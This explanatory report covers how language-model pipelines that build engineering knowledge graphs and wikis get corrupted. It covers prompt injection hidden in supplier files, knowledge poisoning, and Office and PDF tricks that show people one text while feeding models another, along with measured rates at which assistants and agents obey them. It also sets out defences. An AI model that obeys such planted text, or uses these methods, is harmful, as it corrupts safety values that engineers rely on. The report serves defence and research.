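# Prompt injection and document misclassification when a language model builds an engineering knowledge graph

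## How a language model builds a knowledge graph, and how the result becomes wrong

A knowledge graph is a store of entities and the relations between them, often with text descriptions attached. In engineering, the entities are things like pumps, valves, chips and software services, and a relation links an entity to another entity or to a value. Each stored statement, such as "pump P-101 has maximum pressure 80 psi", is a claim. Engineers and AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses the next step) consult these claims when they design or repair something.

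Specialists long wrote engineering knowledge graphs by hand. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) describes that labour as an obstacle to using graphs at scale in machining, and proposes having a language model read the documents and write the claims instead. Ingestion is the whole process of reading a source file and writing facts from it into the graph.

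The files come from physical engineering (standards, data sheets, operating manuals, maintenance records) and from software engineering (design records, tickets, code repositories and their documentation). Hoang and colleagues obtained 4,329 claims from a shop guide and eight research papers on computer-controlled machining. *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs* (Qiao and Dick, 2026) uses 20 data sheets, totaling 1,040 pages, for sensors, processors, power modules and radio parts.

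### From file to claim

A converter turns the PDF, Office file or web page into text. According to the documentation for HKUDS's *LightRAG*, a widely used open-source graph builder, the quality of this step greatly affects everything after it. Qiao and Dick converted their data sheets to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and tables. They left out all figures because interpreting technical drawings was beyond the scope of their work, so any limit that appeared only in a drawing was lost before extraction began.

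Software then cuts the text into chunks. Longer chunks cost less because they need fewer calls to the model, but the model more often misses facts near the start of a long chunk. Hoang and colleagues cut at every paragraph. Qiao and Dick kept each table whole regardless of its length, since a number separated from its column header loses its unit and its conditions.

The extractor, which is the language model together with its prompt, then reads one chunk and outputs claims. In an example from Hoang and colleagues, a sentence says of a milling machine that "it has five axes of motion". The extractor returned three fields, *5-axis CNC milling machine tool*, *has*, and *five axes of motion*, and kept the sentence as context. Even here, the model had to use the previous sentence to identify "it". For the pump, the sentence "The maximum pressure of pump P-101 is 80 psi" becomes the claim (P-101,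 has maximum pressure, 80 psi). A well-designed pipeline also stores the claim's provenance, meaning the document, revision and passage it came from.

When a language model extracts relations from a text, it can change their meaning. The *LightRAG* paper (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a sentence saying that cardiologists assess symptoms to identify potential heart issues becomes the relation "Cardiologists diagnose Heart Disease". This is a reasonable paraphrase, but it makes a stronger claim than the original. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), which describes the best-known graph pipeline, calls extraction a form of summarising and acknowledges that the output may not appear explicitly in the text. A similarly small change to a pressure limit could replace "tested at" with "rated for".

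### From claims to answers

Edge and colleagues at Microsoft built GraphRAG, and Guo and colleagues built LightRAG as a cheaper alternative. Both are forms of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for material relevant to a question and adds it to the model's prompt. Ordinary RAG retrieves passages from the original documents, whereas the graph versions retrieve text the model wrote while ingesting those documents.

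The same pump appears in many chunks, so the pipeline has to merge duplicates. The published version of GraphRAG treats two entities as the same only if their names match exactly, so "P-101" and "Pump P101" stay separate unless someone adds looser matching. The model condenses the descriptions of matching entities into one, and a relation's weight is the number of times it appeared. Three stray copies of an old manual therefore triple the weight of its relations. Numbers need particular care at this step. Qiao and Dick found a data sheet for a wireless chip that used V<sub>DD</sub> for both the operating supply voltage and the absolute maximum, and their pipeline renamed such properties to keep them apart.

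GraphRAG then groups closely connected entities into communities and has the model write a report on each. The model uses the reports on small communities to write those on larger ones. When a user asks a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of reports and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers that score zero, and the model combines the rest into a final answer, starting with the highest-scoring. By then, a sentence from a manual has passed through extraction, a merged description, possibly several levels of reports, and a partial answer.

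In LightRAG, the model writes a short profile of every entity and relation instead of community reports. When a user asks a question, the software matches specific keywords to entities and broad keywords to relations, then adds their immediate neighbours in the graph. It gives the answering model these profiles and excerpts of the original text, so a wrong profile may appear alongside the correct source text.

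### The LLM wiki

In a newer design, the model writes linked pages. *LLM Wiki*, a short note by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (April 2026), proposes a folder of raw sources that the model may read but never change, a second folder of linked Markdown pages that the model writes, and a file of conventions for maintaining them. To add a source, the model reads it, writes a summary page and revises every page the source bears on, perhaps 10 to 15. Users ask questions of the wiki, and good answers are added as new pages. The model also periodically runs a "lint", a check for contradictions, outdated claims and missing links. Links between pages serve the same purpose as relations in a graph, so what follows about claims applies to both designs.

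Karpathy adds sources one at a time and reads the updates, though he notes that others may prefer to load many at once with less supervision. Engineering users have reasons to load in bulk. One commenter under the note maintains about 7,500 pages describing a mail server, some 30 networked machines and the software that builds and tests code on them. Scheduled scripts export live configurations, interface specifications and code changes into the collection. The commenter regards the result as the operational source of truth, whereas Karpathy reserved that status for the raw files.

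Ming, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval as Reasoning*, built and tested a full version at Tencent. For each passage, the system picks up to five existing pages, then generates, checks and applies updates. An agent answering questions can then search the wiki, read pages and follow links. The design is good at combining documents. On questions that needed four or more sources, it scored 55.4%, against 30.4% for plain keyword search over passages. On questions that needed only one source, it scored 76.0%, against 75.4% for keyword search and 55.8% for GraphRAG. Ming and colleagues note that compiled pages sometimes lose fine local detail. A pressure limit held in one document is that kind of detail. Their test collection was modern Chinese prose, so the figures apply only loosely to pump manuals.

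This wiki had seven recurring kinds of error, even though nobody had attacked it. Broken links made up between 29% and 64% of the detected errors, depending on the collection, and ordinary code can find them. Unsupported facts and contradictions between pages were harder to find because a model had to make another pass, checking the pages against the sources.

### Pump P-101 and four causes of corruption

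An invented set of files shows where wrong claims come from. All of them concern pump P-101, whose true limit is 80 psi:

- (a) the approved manual, revision C, which prints the 80 psi limit in its footer;
- (b) revision B of the same manual, now superseded, which says 100 psi;
- (c) a software test file containing the value 800 psi, there to check that a program rejects absurd input;
- (d) a bulletin from an outside supplier, in two versions. One carries an instruction that a person looking at the page does not see, telling the model how to record the pump's limit. The other has no instruction and simply states, falsely, that the limit is now 120 psi.

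A **conversion gap** is a difference between what a person sees in a file and the text the converter passes to the model. For example, an engineer who opens the PDF of revision C sees the 80 psi limit in the footer of every page. If the converter discards footers, revision C enters the graph without its limit. Improving the extractor's prompt can't fix this, because the number isn't in the text the extractor receives.

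**Misclassification** means assigning a document the wrong kind or status. Revision B converts cleanly and the extractor reads it correctly, but the graph now gives 100 psi because the pipeline treated a superseded manual as current. The test file's status may be correct, but the pipeline gets its kind wrong by treating it as a specification. Ordinary clerical mistakes like these have physical results. Hoang and colleagues list an outdated cutting-speed chart among the errors that end in scrap, rework or defects that surface only after a catastrophic failure.

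Both of these can happen without an attacker, but the two versions of the bulletin require one, or at least somebody with a motive to write them.

**Prompt injection** is text in a source that the model follows as an instruction, although the pipeline supplied it as data. A language model receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel. The hidden line in the bulletin exploits this, so the model follows that line instead of reporting what the document states about the pump.

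**Knowledge poisoning** is the planting of false statements in a corpus so that a system later repeats them. It needs no instruction. The second bulletin says 120 psi, the extractor records that it says 120 psi, and every component has worked as designed. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model has nothing to find here. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, assume an attacker of just this sort, who can add text to the collection and has no access to the graph or the software. (Security writers also use "poisoning" more widely. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) applies it to any lasting corruption of training data, model weights or the memory a system retrieves from. The bulletin leaves the model itself untouched.)

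A single case can have more than one of these causes. A hidden instruction reaches the extractor only because the converter passes on text that people do not see. This is also a conversion error, the opposite of the lost footer, where the converter dropped text that people do see. The false bulletin does the most harm where the pipeline gives a supplier's notice the same authority as an approved manual. The causes are still worth separating because fixing one may not fix the others.

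The best accuracy figures for engineering graphs come from Qiao and Dick, who compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 on their data sheets: a staged pipeline and a single prompt that asked for the whole graph at once. A language model judged a property faithful if the passage recorded as its source supported it. The staged pipeline scored 98.8% and the single prompt 76.1%. Part of the difference is due to bad citation, because the single prompt also lost credit wherever its supporting quotation did not match the text exactly. This is still a strong result for extraction, and careful staging looks well worth the effort. But the claims of 100, 800 and 120 psi would all count as faithful, because their source passages contain those numbers. The missing footer would not lower the score either, because the comparison starts from the converted text. The score does not measure whether a passage was complete,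 current, of the right kind or true.

### Why the error stays

In ordinary RAG, a bad document does damage when a search retrieves it, and removing the document stops the damage. When a model builds a graph or wiki, it reads the source once, and later queries go to what it wrote. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026), a study of the economics of LLM wikis, describes raw material as compiled once, with all subsequent queries directed at the wiki. Avoiding repeated reading is the reason to build a graph or wiki, but it also means that if the model missed the word "superseded" on the cover of revision B, later queries won't return to the document and catch the mistake.

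Many questions can depend on the same claim. An engineer may ask what pressure P-101 can take, where to set the relief valve, which pump could replace it, or when the control software should raise an alarm, and each answer depends on the same stored number. Liang and colleagues used this to design an attack in which a single false relation corrupts every answer that relies on it.

Adding new documents does not reliably remove the error. As Guo and colleagues describe it, LightRAG builds a small graph from each new document alone, then takes the union of its entities and relations with those already in the graph. A union removes nothing, so if revision B gives a pump's limit as 100 psi and revision C lowers it to 80, adding revision C does not in itself remove the 100. By default, the current software also stops updating an entity's description once the entity has drawn on more than a set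 number of text chunks, on the reasoning that the description is already rich enough. That seems reasonable for a general encyclopedia, but if a heavily documented pump's limit has just been lowered, its description may leave out the latest document, which is the one that matters.

HKUDS's software can delete a document, then rebuild the affected entities and relations from the remaining material. This helps when someone knows which document caused the error. But in a wiki that saves its answers as pages, the model may by then have copied the wrong number into pages not generated directly from any source document, such as a pump comparison that an engineer requested. One commenter on Karpathy's note worried that a model's own mistakes could also gradually become accepted as fact when it repeatedly rewrites its pages.

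The lint step should catch some of the P-101 errors. If one page gives a limit of 80 psi and another gives 100, a model told to look for contradictions has a decent chance of finding the conflict. But if the converter dropped the footer of revision C, 100 psi is the only limit in the store, so the pages all agree and the check passes.

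## Deciding which sources may enter

Before choosing which sources to admit, a team needs a list of every route by which text can reach the extractor. For each route, it should identify who can save files there and who likely wrote the text in them, since these may be different people. For example, when an engineer saves a supplier's email attachment to the shared drive, the drive records the engineer's name, but the supplier wrote the text.

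| Route | Who can save text there | Whose words may come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Staff and contractors with editing rights | Anyone who has emailed them a file |
| Supplier portal | The supplier's staff, or anyone with a stolen login | The supplier's own subcontractors |
| Tickets | Staff, and customers too if incoming email opens a ticket | Authors of quoted emails and pasted logs |
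| Web clipping | The engineer who clips the page | The site's operator, advertisers and commenters |
| Code repository | Developers with permission to merge changes | Authors of outside libraries and their documentation |
| AI-written notes | Any model that can save its answers | Everyone whose text the model read |

The list also exposes ordinary mistakes, such as pointing the pipeline at a whole repository when only the documentation folder is relevant. That mistake lets in the test file with the 800 psi value.

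The pipeline may later ingest an AI-written note, such as a saved pump comparison, as the company's own work even if the model drew on the false supplier bulletin. A sensible rule is to give each note the lowest trust level of any document the model read to write it. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the NSA, CISA and FBI with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, similarly recommends that an AI system's output generally keep the confidentiality classification of its input.

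### What an attacker needs

An attacker usually needs only to contribute one document. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot see or change the model and does not know its standing instructions. This attacker adds text through legitimate channels, such as product reviews, support tickets or web pages that the system indexes.

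In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The recruiter's software passes the CV to a model for scoring, and the model may follow the instruction even though the applicant never had access to the software. He argues that developers can reduce this risk but may never eliminate it, because current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Developers therefore have good reason to control what reaches the model.

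Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an indirect prompt injection may not need a user. Ingestion often runs without one, with a scheduled job reading new files overnight.

Ahmed and colleagues let their attacker send the chatbot unlimited test questions, but an outside supplier attacking a customer's internal engineering graph normally can't query it to see whether a planted line worked. The supplier can still test the line on a private copy of GraphRAG or LightRAG, since both are public. The supplier also has to use the customer's name for the pump, but that name, "P-101", may well appear on the purchase order.

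### Is offline extraction safe?

In *KEO*, Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge graph from aviation maintenance records. They state that extraction "does not pose major security risks" because it is an offline preprocessing stage. They say this when discussing the choice between GPT-4o, an external model, and Phi-4-mini, which can run locally. They tried both for extraction but insisted on local models for answering questions, so the risk they had in mind seems to be sensitive data leaving the organisation.

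Their statement is reasonable for the data they used, which came from a fixed set of 2,748 Federal Aviation Administration incident records, each one to three sentences long. No supplier could add a bulletin to that set. The statement is wrong as a general rule, because "offline" only means that extraction happens before anyone asks a question. The extractor still reads whatever the documents contain, and the protected answering stage then relies on the extractor's output.

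KEO's answers could depend heavily on who submits records. Like GraphRAG, KEO weights relations by frequency, and it prefers heavier ones when it selects material for an answer. In one example, the link between frozen fuel tank sumps and an engine quitting has a weight of 21, and the link between water in the fuel system and the same failure has a weight of 8. If outsiders could file records, 14 invented reports linking water to engine failure would reverse that order.

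### How common are planted instructions?

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). An automated search for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers labelled the matches, grouping near-identical cases, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. More than half of the matches were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

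The study's headline total is higher, at 15,387. It includes 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines. Khodayari and colleagues searched those services specifically for injection phrases, so these instances can't be used to estimate how common injections are. The Common Crawl figures alone give a rate of about one page in 124,000.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande, April 2026) used several editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. Software searched for known phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the results. The category Google calls malicious, which includes attempts to steal data or delete files, grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

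Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Some of the rise may come from differences in which pages each edition of the archive contains. Google found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners. The security company Forcepoint searched the web separately and found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

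Neither study gives a rate for a company's internal documents. Common Crawl holds public pages, while tickets, shared drives and supplier portals normally sit behind a login. The rate is only a rough guide even for web clippings. A team that clipped 500 pages at random would have about a 0.4% chance of picking up one of these instructions, but engineers don't clip at random and the known cases cluster on a few hosts. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because a phrase search can miss disguised wording, other languages and text inside images.

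The web instructions also differ in purpose from an attack on an engineering knowledge graph. Most are meant to disrupt scrapers, protect content or expose bots. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers, and none of the listed objectives is to alter a technical value. Someone who wanted to change a pump's limit would write an instruction for that pump and for the kind of software pipeline that builds the graph.

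Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, asking each to summarise the page. When given plain text, the models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time, and the small models did so 8.0% of the time. This result is relevant because extractors often receive plain text, but the test used generic instructions and a summarising task, so it can't show how an extractor would respond to a tailored instruction. Neither scan would detect knowledge poisoning, which needs no instruction.

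Some findings do carry over to admission decisions:

- About 87% of all the confirmed instances were invisible to a person viewing the page. An engineer who reads a page before clipping it will probably miss them.
- In Common Crawl, about 19% came from people other than the site's operator, mostly in hosted material such as job adverts. A reputable web address does not establish who wrote the text.
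- Among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Waiting for a site to clean itself up is a poor defence.

### Setting trust levels

Many systems treat every document the same after admitting it. *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, instead recommends at least three tiers of trust. The top tier, which receives full trust, is reviewed material from authorised staff and official systems.

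The tiers are a good idea, but full trust is too generous. Revision B of the manual came from an official system, and the company's own developers wrote the 800 psi test file. It's safer for a trust level to determine what a source's claims may change in the graph. For P-101, the levels could be:

- **Controlled documents**, which the company's document-control office issues. Their claims may set or replace a pressure limit.
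- **Supplier documents**, which a member of staff has obtained from a known supplier address. Their claims enter under the supplier's name, and cannot replace a controlled value until an engineer agrees.
- **Open material**, such as tickets, web clippings and most AI-written notes. Staff can search it, but the pipeline writes no design values from it without individual approval.

David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the party whose information it is processing, a rule he takes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. Applied to this scheme, the rule would let an extractor reading a supplier's bulletin do no more to the graph than the supplier could. If the hidden line makes the extractor output a limit of 800 psi, the graph records 800 psi as the supplier's claim and keeps the approved 80 psi.

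Ordinary code has to enforce this when it writes to the graph. An instruction in the extractor's prompt would be weak protection, since injections are designed to override the prompt. The code should also take the trust level from the route and the verified origin, never from the document's wording, because anyone can type "approved" on a cover page. Even when the origin is genuine, the document's kind and status still need a separate check.

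### The manifest and the admission procedure

A manifest lists the approved source files. The entry for revision C would record where the file came from, its revision, the revision it replaces, its trust level, who approved it and when, and its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short code that software calculates from every byte of a file, so changing even one character will almost certainly produce a different code.

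New material needs a clear way onto the list:

1. A member of staff submits the file and states where it came from.
2. Software calculates the hash and puts the file in quarantine, a holding area that the extractor can't read.
3. A named approver who knows the equipment confirms the origin independently. For the supplier bulletin, that means contacting the supplier through details the company already holds, because an attacker may control any phone number printed in the bulletin.
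4. The approver checks the revision, assigns a trust level and digitally signs the manifest entry.
5. Just before conversion, software recalculates the hash. If it doesn't match an approved entry, the file goes back to quarantine.

People who can upload files should not be able to edit the manifest, or an attacker could approve a file they had planted. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a signed, append-only record of changes, so that no single party can alter the history unnoticed. They also advise checking data before ingesting it and not storing anything suspicious.

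Their guidance is mainly about data for training models, and parts of it work poorly for a knowledge graph. The agencies suggest outnumbering poisoned examples with good ones, but they limit this advice to training, and in a graph it could leave the false 120 psi in place. For data crawled from the web, they suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, but a pump's true limit may appear in one current manual while a dozen sites still host the old one.

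Phrase filters have a limited role in step 3. Khodayari and colleagues report that OWASP, a software-security organisation which ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications, advises developers to treat external content as untrusted and filter it for known injection patterns. David C is wary of such filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. They also raise false alarms, and a company's own security training notes could easily trigger one. A match is therefore a good reason for the approver to look closely at a file, but the lack of one does little to justify admitting it.

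### What a hash proves

A matching hash shows that the file is the same one the approver saw. This is useful for web sources because the content at an address can change. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe attackers buying expired domains that a published dataset still points to, then replacing the content. For some datasets, buying enough domains for an effective attack cost as little as $60. A team that clips a web page should therefore save a copy, hash it and ingest only the saved copy.

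The hash does not show that the contents are true, current or harmless. Revision B has a valid hash, and so does the bulletin that gives 120 psi. An approver who looks only at the visible page of the other bulletin also approves its hidden instruction. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved or issued the file, but a supplier can sign a false statement. The agencies similarly warn that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can't by themselves establish whether the content is true.

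Hashes also react to harmless changes. Re-saving a PDF can alter its bytes without altering a word, and the file then needs approval again.

### The cost of waiting

Strict admission can keep a wrong number in the graph. While revision C waits in quarantine, engineers still see revision B's 100 psi. If the approver is on holiday for two weeks, that dangerous value stays in use until they return.

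One remedy is to mark the existing claim as under review, without showing the new value, when a newer document about the same pump arrives. But anyone who can submit a document could then trigger warnings, and engineers would learn to ignore them if there were too many. It seems reasonable to let only documents from document control and known suppliers trigger automatic warnings. Approvers also need deputies and deadlines, and safety notices need a faster queue.

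When approval is slow, people are more likely to bypass it. An engineer who needs a bulletin today may paste it into a ticket, where the pipeline picks it up with less information about its origin. The guidance from NSA, CISA and FBI contains no figures for such delays, though a trial on UK building regulations measured how filtering by manifest affects answers. Without better evidence, the strictest checks belong on values where an error could injure someone or damage equipment, and checks can be looser for details such as a pump's paint colour.

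Some sources change too quickly for anyone to approve every version, such as machine configurations that a script exports every hour. An approver can instead review the script and list the fields it may update, and the pipeline can reject changes to any other field. Free-text fields in the export still need the same treatment as tickets, because anyone who can edit a machine's description can write text that the extractor will read.

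## Converting files to text without adding or losing content

Converting an approved file to text can add or lose content, even if the file hasn't changed since approval. Teams can easily miss this because most pipelines don't show the converted text to anyone.

### What a format check can catch

The simplest check compares a file's claimed format with its bytes. A PDF normally begins with the characters "%PDF". Word, Excel and PowerPoint files all begin with the marker of a ZIP archive, because each is a package of smaller files, so software has to read the package's list of contents to tell them apart.

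The check takes almost no effort and catches ordinary accidents. For example, if a login to the supplier portal has expired, a download script may save the login page under the name of the pump manual.

Checking that a file is valid doesn't show whether the converter will read it as a person does. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 210 Office files whose displayed content differs from what a converter extracts. Microsoft's validation software found no errors in any of them. Malware scanners don't help either, since these files contain no malicious code.

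### Where the two versions part

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, traces the differences to three decisions every converter makes: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply the display rules, and what order to write the text in.

A Word file stores its main text in one component and its headers, footers and footnotes in others. A converter that reads only the main component produces fluent, accurate text but leaves out the headers, footers and footnotes.

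Display rules matter most in spreadsheets, which store a cell's number separately from the rule for showing it. In Li's example, a budget cell stores 1,000,000, but Excel shows $1,000 because the cell's format divides by a thousand. An engineer might use the same format to store a pump's pressure limit as 552,000 pascals and show it as 552 under the heading "kPa". A converter that ignores the format would record the limit as 552,000 kPa.

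Reading order matters most on slides, where text boxes have positions but no set sequence. Li placed four boxes in two rows, with the right-hand box in each row slightly higher than the left-hand one. Four of the five PowerPoint converters read the boxes in the wrong order.

Li tested which parts of an Office file converters read by putting unique marker strings in places where the file can hold text, running ten widely used open-source converters, and searching their output for the markers. In 31 of these places, which Li calls channels, at least one converter's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of the 31, a converter picked up text that a person does not see, and in the other 12 it dropped text that a person does see. Ten of the 19 were in PowerPoint, and eight of the 12 were in Word.

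Four of the converters handle all three formats. In each cell of this table, the first number is how many hidden channels the converter read, and the second is how many visible channels it dropped.

| Converter | Word | Excel | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Tika | 3 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| markitdown | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| unstructured | 1 / 6 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 1 |
| Docling | 1 / 4 | 1 / 2 | 4 / 1 |

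Tika loses the least visible text but lets in the most hidden text. Docling lets in the least hidden text but drops four kinds of visible text from Word files. Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a separate test of 13 tools, and warn that upgrading a converter for better coverage may also let in more hidden text. Counting the kinds of text each converter drops or lets in is a crude way to choose between them, because one dropped footer could matter more than nine kinds of hidden label.

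Tika was also the only one of seven spreadsheet converters to write $1,000 for the budget cell. But its advantage is limited. When Liu and colleagues used a format that shows fixed text instead of the number, all eight spreadsheet tools they tested, including Tika, wrote the stored number.

All eight tools also wrote out stale formula results. A cell can hold both a formula and the result of its last calculation. In one test file, Excel recalculated the formula on opening and showed 57,299, while a converter without a formula engine read the stored 92,874. An attacker planted the stored number, but a script that changes a pump's inlet pressure without recalculating the sheet could also leave an old result in the file.

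Li then looked for the risky features in 2,229 real files from a public research collection and national open-data portals:

- Of 1,000 Word documents, 56% had text in a footer, 24% in a header, 13% in a footnote and 12% in a text box. Hidden text appeared in 7%.
- Of 917 spreadsheets, 7% had a number format that materially changed a displayed value, and 6% had a hidden sheet.
- Of 312 presentations, 71% had speaker notes and 5% had text beyond the edge of a slide.

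Many of those footers probably hold only a page number, so the 56% overstates how often losing a footer does harm. The spreadsheet figure is more worrying for an engineering graph, because most converters would take a wrong number from those files. All of these features are too common to serve as a warning sign on their own.

### Misleading a model without an instruction

Li built five attacks from these differences. None of them tells the model to do anything. The percentages are success rates across all the systems tested:

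- A number format makes a total of 1,000,000 appear as $1,000 (88%).
- Hidden text adds a false security certification to a report (65%).
- A hidden "un" sits in front of the visible word "authorized", and the converter joins them (61%).
- A manual gives a pump's maximum safe pressure only in its footer, which the converter drops (58%).
- A slide reads "Contractor indemnifies Client", but the converter takes the boxes in reverse order (50%).

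Four of the eight systems were chat assistants (Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT), and four were coding agents (Antigravity, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code), which can choose their own tools for opening a file. Li ran each attack ten times on each system and counted a success when the answer adopted the attacker's reading without mentioning a discrepancy. The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, and at least one attack succeeded in all ten trials on every system. Li used only a few documents for each attack, so the repetitions mainly show how consistently a system misreads those files.

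Failure rates depended more on the software that prepared the file than on the company that made the model. Google's Gemini assistant failed every trial, while Google's Antigravity agent failed 22% of trials. Claude's assistant failed 80%, and Claude Code failed 24%. Antigravity and Claude Code often unpacked the file and inspected its parts. GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex mostly relied on standard conversion and failed 86% and 82%, respectively.

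An extractor in an ingestion pipeline usually doesn't have the original file. Li tested that situation by giving three models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, only the text that markitdown produced. All three gave the attacker's answer in every trial of four attacks, and the correct answer in every trial with a clean version of the file. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the line items, but they matched because the converter had inflated those as well.

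Liu and colleagues reached much the same conclusion after testing 21 ways to make an Office file show a reader one thing and give a model another. Four commercial services that accept Office files returned the planted fact in 48% to 76% of trials. Three Claude models of different strength, using the same conversion software, were vulnerable to the same 16 methods. A team is therefore unlikely to solve this problem by buying a better extractor.

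### How pump P-101 loses its limit

Li's pump manual, with its 80 psi limit in the footer, closely matches revision C of the P-101 manual. Suppose document control also keeps revision C as a Word file, and the pipeline ingests that version:

1. The main text links to the footer, but the file stores the footer as a separate component.
2. The converter reads only the main text. Its output has the maintenance steps and part numbers, but no pressure limit.
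3. The extractor turns this text into accurate claims, none of which concerns maximum pressure.
4. The graph already holds 100 psi from revision B, and nothing in the new claims contradicts it.

When Li asked the three models for the pump's maximum pressure, they answered "not stated", which is fair when a model has only one file. In a knowledge graph, however, an older document can supply the missing value, and the engineer receives 100 psi with a genuine manual as its source.

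Most of the guards described so far would not catch this. The file's format is valid, its hash matches the manifest, and it has no hidden text for a filter to remove. Comparing the output with a second converter's may not help either, because python-docx, unstructured and markitdown all drop this footer.

An easy extra check is to list the values that each kind of document must supply. The pipeline would then hold any pump manual that yields no maximum pressure. This would catch revision C, but not a manual that gives one limit in the main text and a lower one for hot water in a footnote. The company can also ask its authors to put limits in the main text, as Li did in the clean version of the test file.

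If the converter keeps the footer but writes it at the end, the extractor may find "maximum 80 psi" in a chunk that doesn't mention P-101. The pipeline should attach the document's title and equipment number to the footer text before splitting the document into chunks.

### PDFs that show one text and supply another

A PDF page is a set of drawing commands that refer to characters by code. The font gives the shape for each code, and a separate table can map the code to a letter or digit for software to read. The PDF standard doesn't require that letter or digit to match the shape.

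Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, searched for differences of this kind. They generated many small variations of PDF structures, ran them through several programs, and kept those where the page looked stable while the extracted text differed from it. They ended up with 25 distinct mechanisms in four groups:

- **Replacement text** (3). The page shows 80 psi, but the character table or an accessibility label tells the converter that it says 120.
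- **Hidden text** (11). The file contains words that the page doesn't visibly show, perhaps because they are transparent, lie under another object or sit outside the page.
- **Reading order** (3). Every word is visible, but the file stores the words in a different order from the one a person would follow.
- **Font decoding** (8). The font lacks some of its information. The page still looks right, and each converter guesses the text in its own way.

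All 16 PDF programs tested were vulnerable to some of the 25 mechanisms. Adobe Acrobat was vulnerable to the fewest, 9, and PDFium to the most, 22. The seven commercial language-model services were vulnerable to between 12 and 21, counting a mechanism if it misled the service at least once in ten attempts. In 1,260 runs with the mechanism removed from the file, no service gave the planted answer.

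The last two groups can cause errors without an attacker. If a data sheet lists pump names in the left column and pressure limits in the right, a converter may write out all the names and then all the limits, so the extractor has to infer which limit belongs to P-101. Liu and Ming found missing font information in nearly 7% of 4,722 academic papers, mostly because of the typesetting software.

Existing filters remove only some hidden text. OpenDataLoader, a converter with built-in protection against hidden text, removed tiny, nearly invisible text and disabled layers, but still passed on transparent text and text outside the page. The commercial service Kimi mostly removed standalone hidden paragraphs, and its filtering was much less effective against a few hidden characters on the same line as a visible answer. This is a serious weakness for engineering values, because one hidden zero can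 turn 80 psi into 800 psi.

Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for the structures behind the 25 mechanisms. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper on average, while converting the pages to images and running character recognition took over 20 seconds. It caught all 25 of their own examples, which is expected because they wrote its rules for those examples. They checked 30 of the academic papers with missing font information and found no attacks. The rules for replacement text and for hidden text each flagged fewer than 0.5% of 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web. The scanner is useful for deciding which PDFs need a closer look, but it flags too many harmless papers to block files automatically.

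### Looking for hidden instructions

Other detectors look specifically for hidden instructions, like the line in the supplier's first bulletin. They work on the original file because converting it to plain text removes the evidence that words were white, tiny or off the page.

In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested detection of hidden instructions on 29,322 generated PDFs, 9,774 of which contained one. They paired attacked files with harmlessly altered copies of the same documents, so that a detector couldn't score well just by noticing that software had edited a file. They also put all versions of a document in either the training data or the test data, never both.

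Thienpreecha and Subramanian's best detector combined features of the PDF's structure with its extracted text. On 2,919 test files, it missed 2 of 973 attacks and raised 78 false alarms among 1,946 harmless files. Meta's PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, found about 25% of the attacks. A detector that used only structure also did poorly. Another text-only detector got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted that result after finding that the detector relied on telltale phrases left by their file generator.

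The 78 false alarms are 4% of the harmless files. The detector's 95.9% accuracy on the matched pairs implies that nearly all of them were altered copies, about 8% of which would have been flagged. Even 4% is a lot when attacks are rare. If 10 files in 10,000 contained a hidden instruction and the same rates applied, a reviewer would have to check about 400 harmless files along with the 10.

The test files were also synthetic, single-page documents. The detector did much worse on some hiding methods that were absent from its training. When instructions were spelled out as acrostics, it scored the attacked file higher in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

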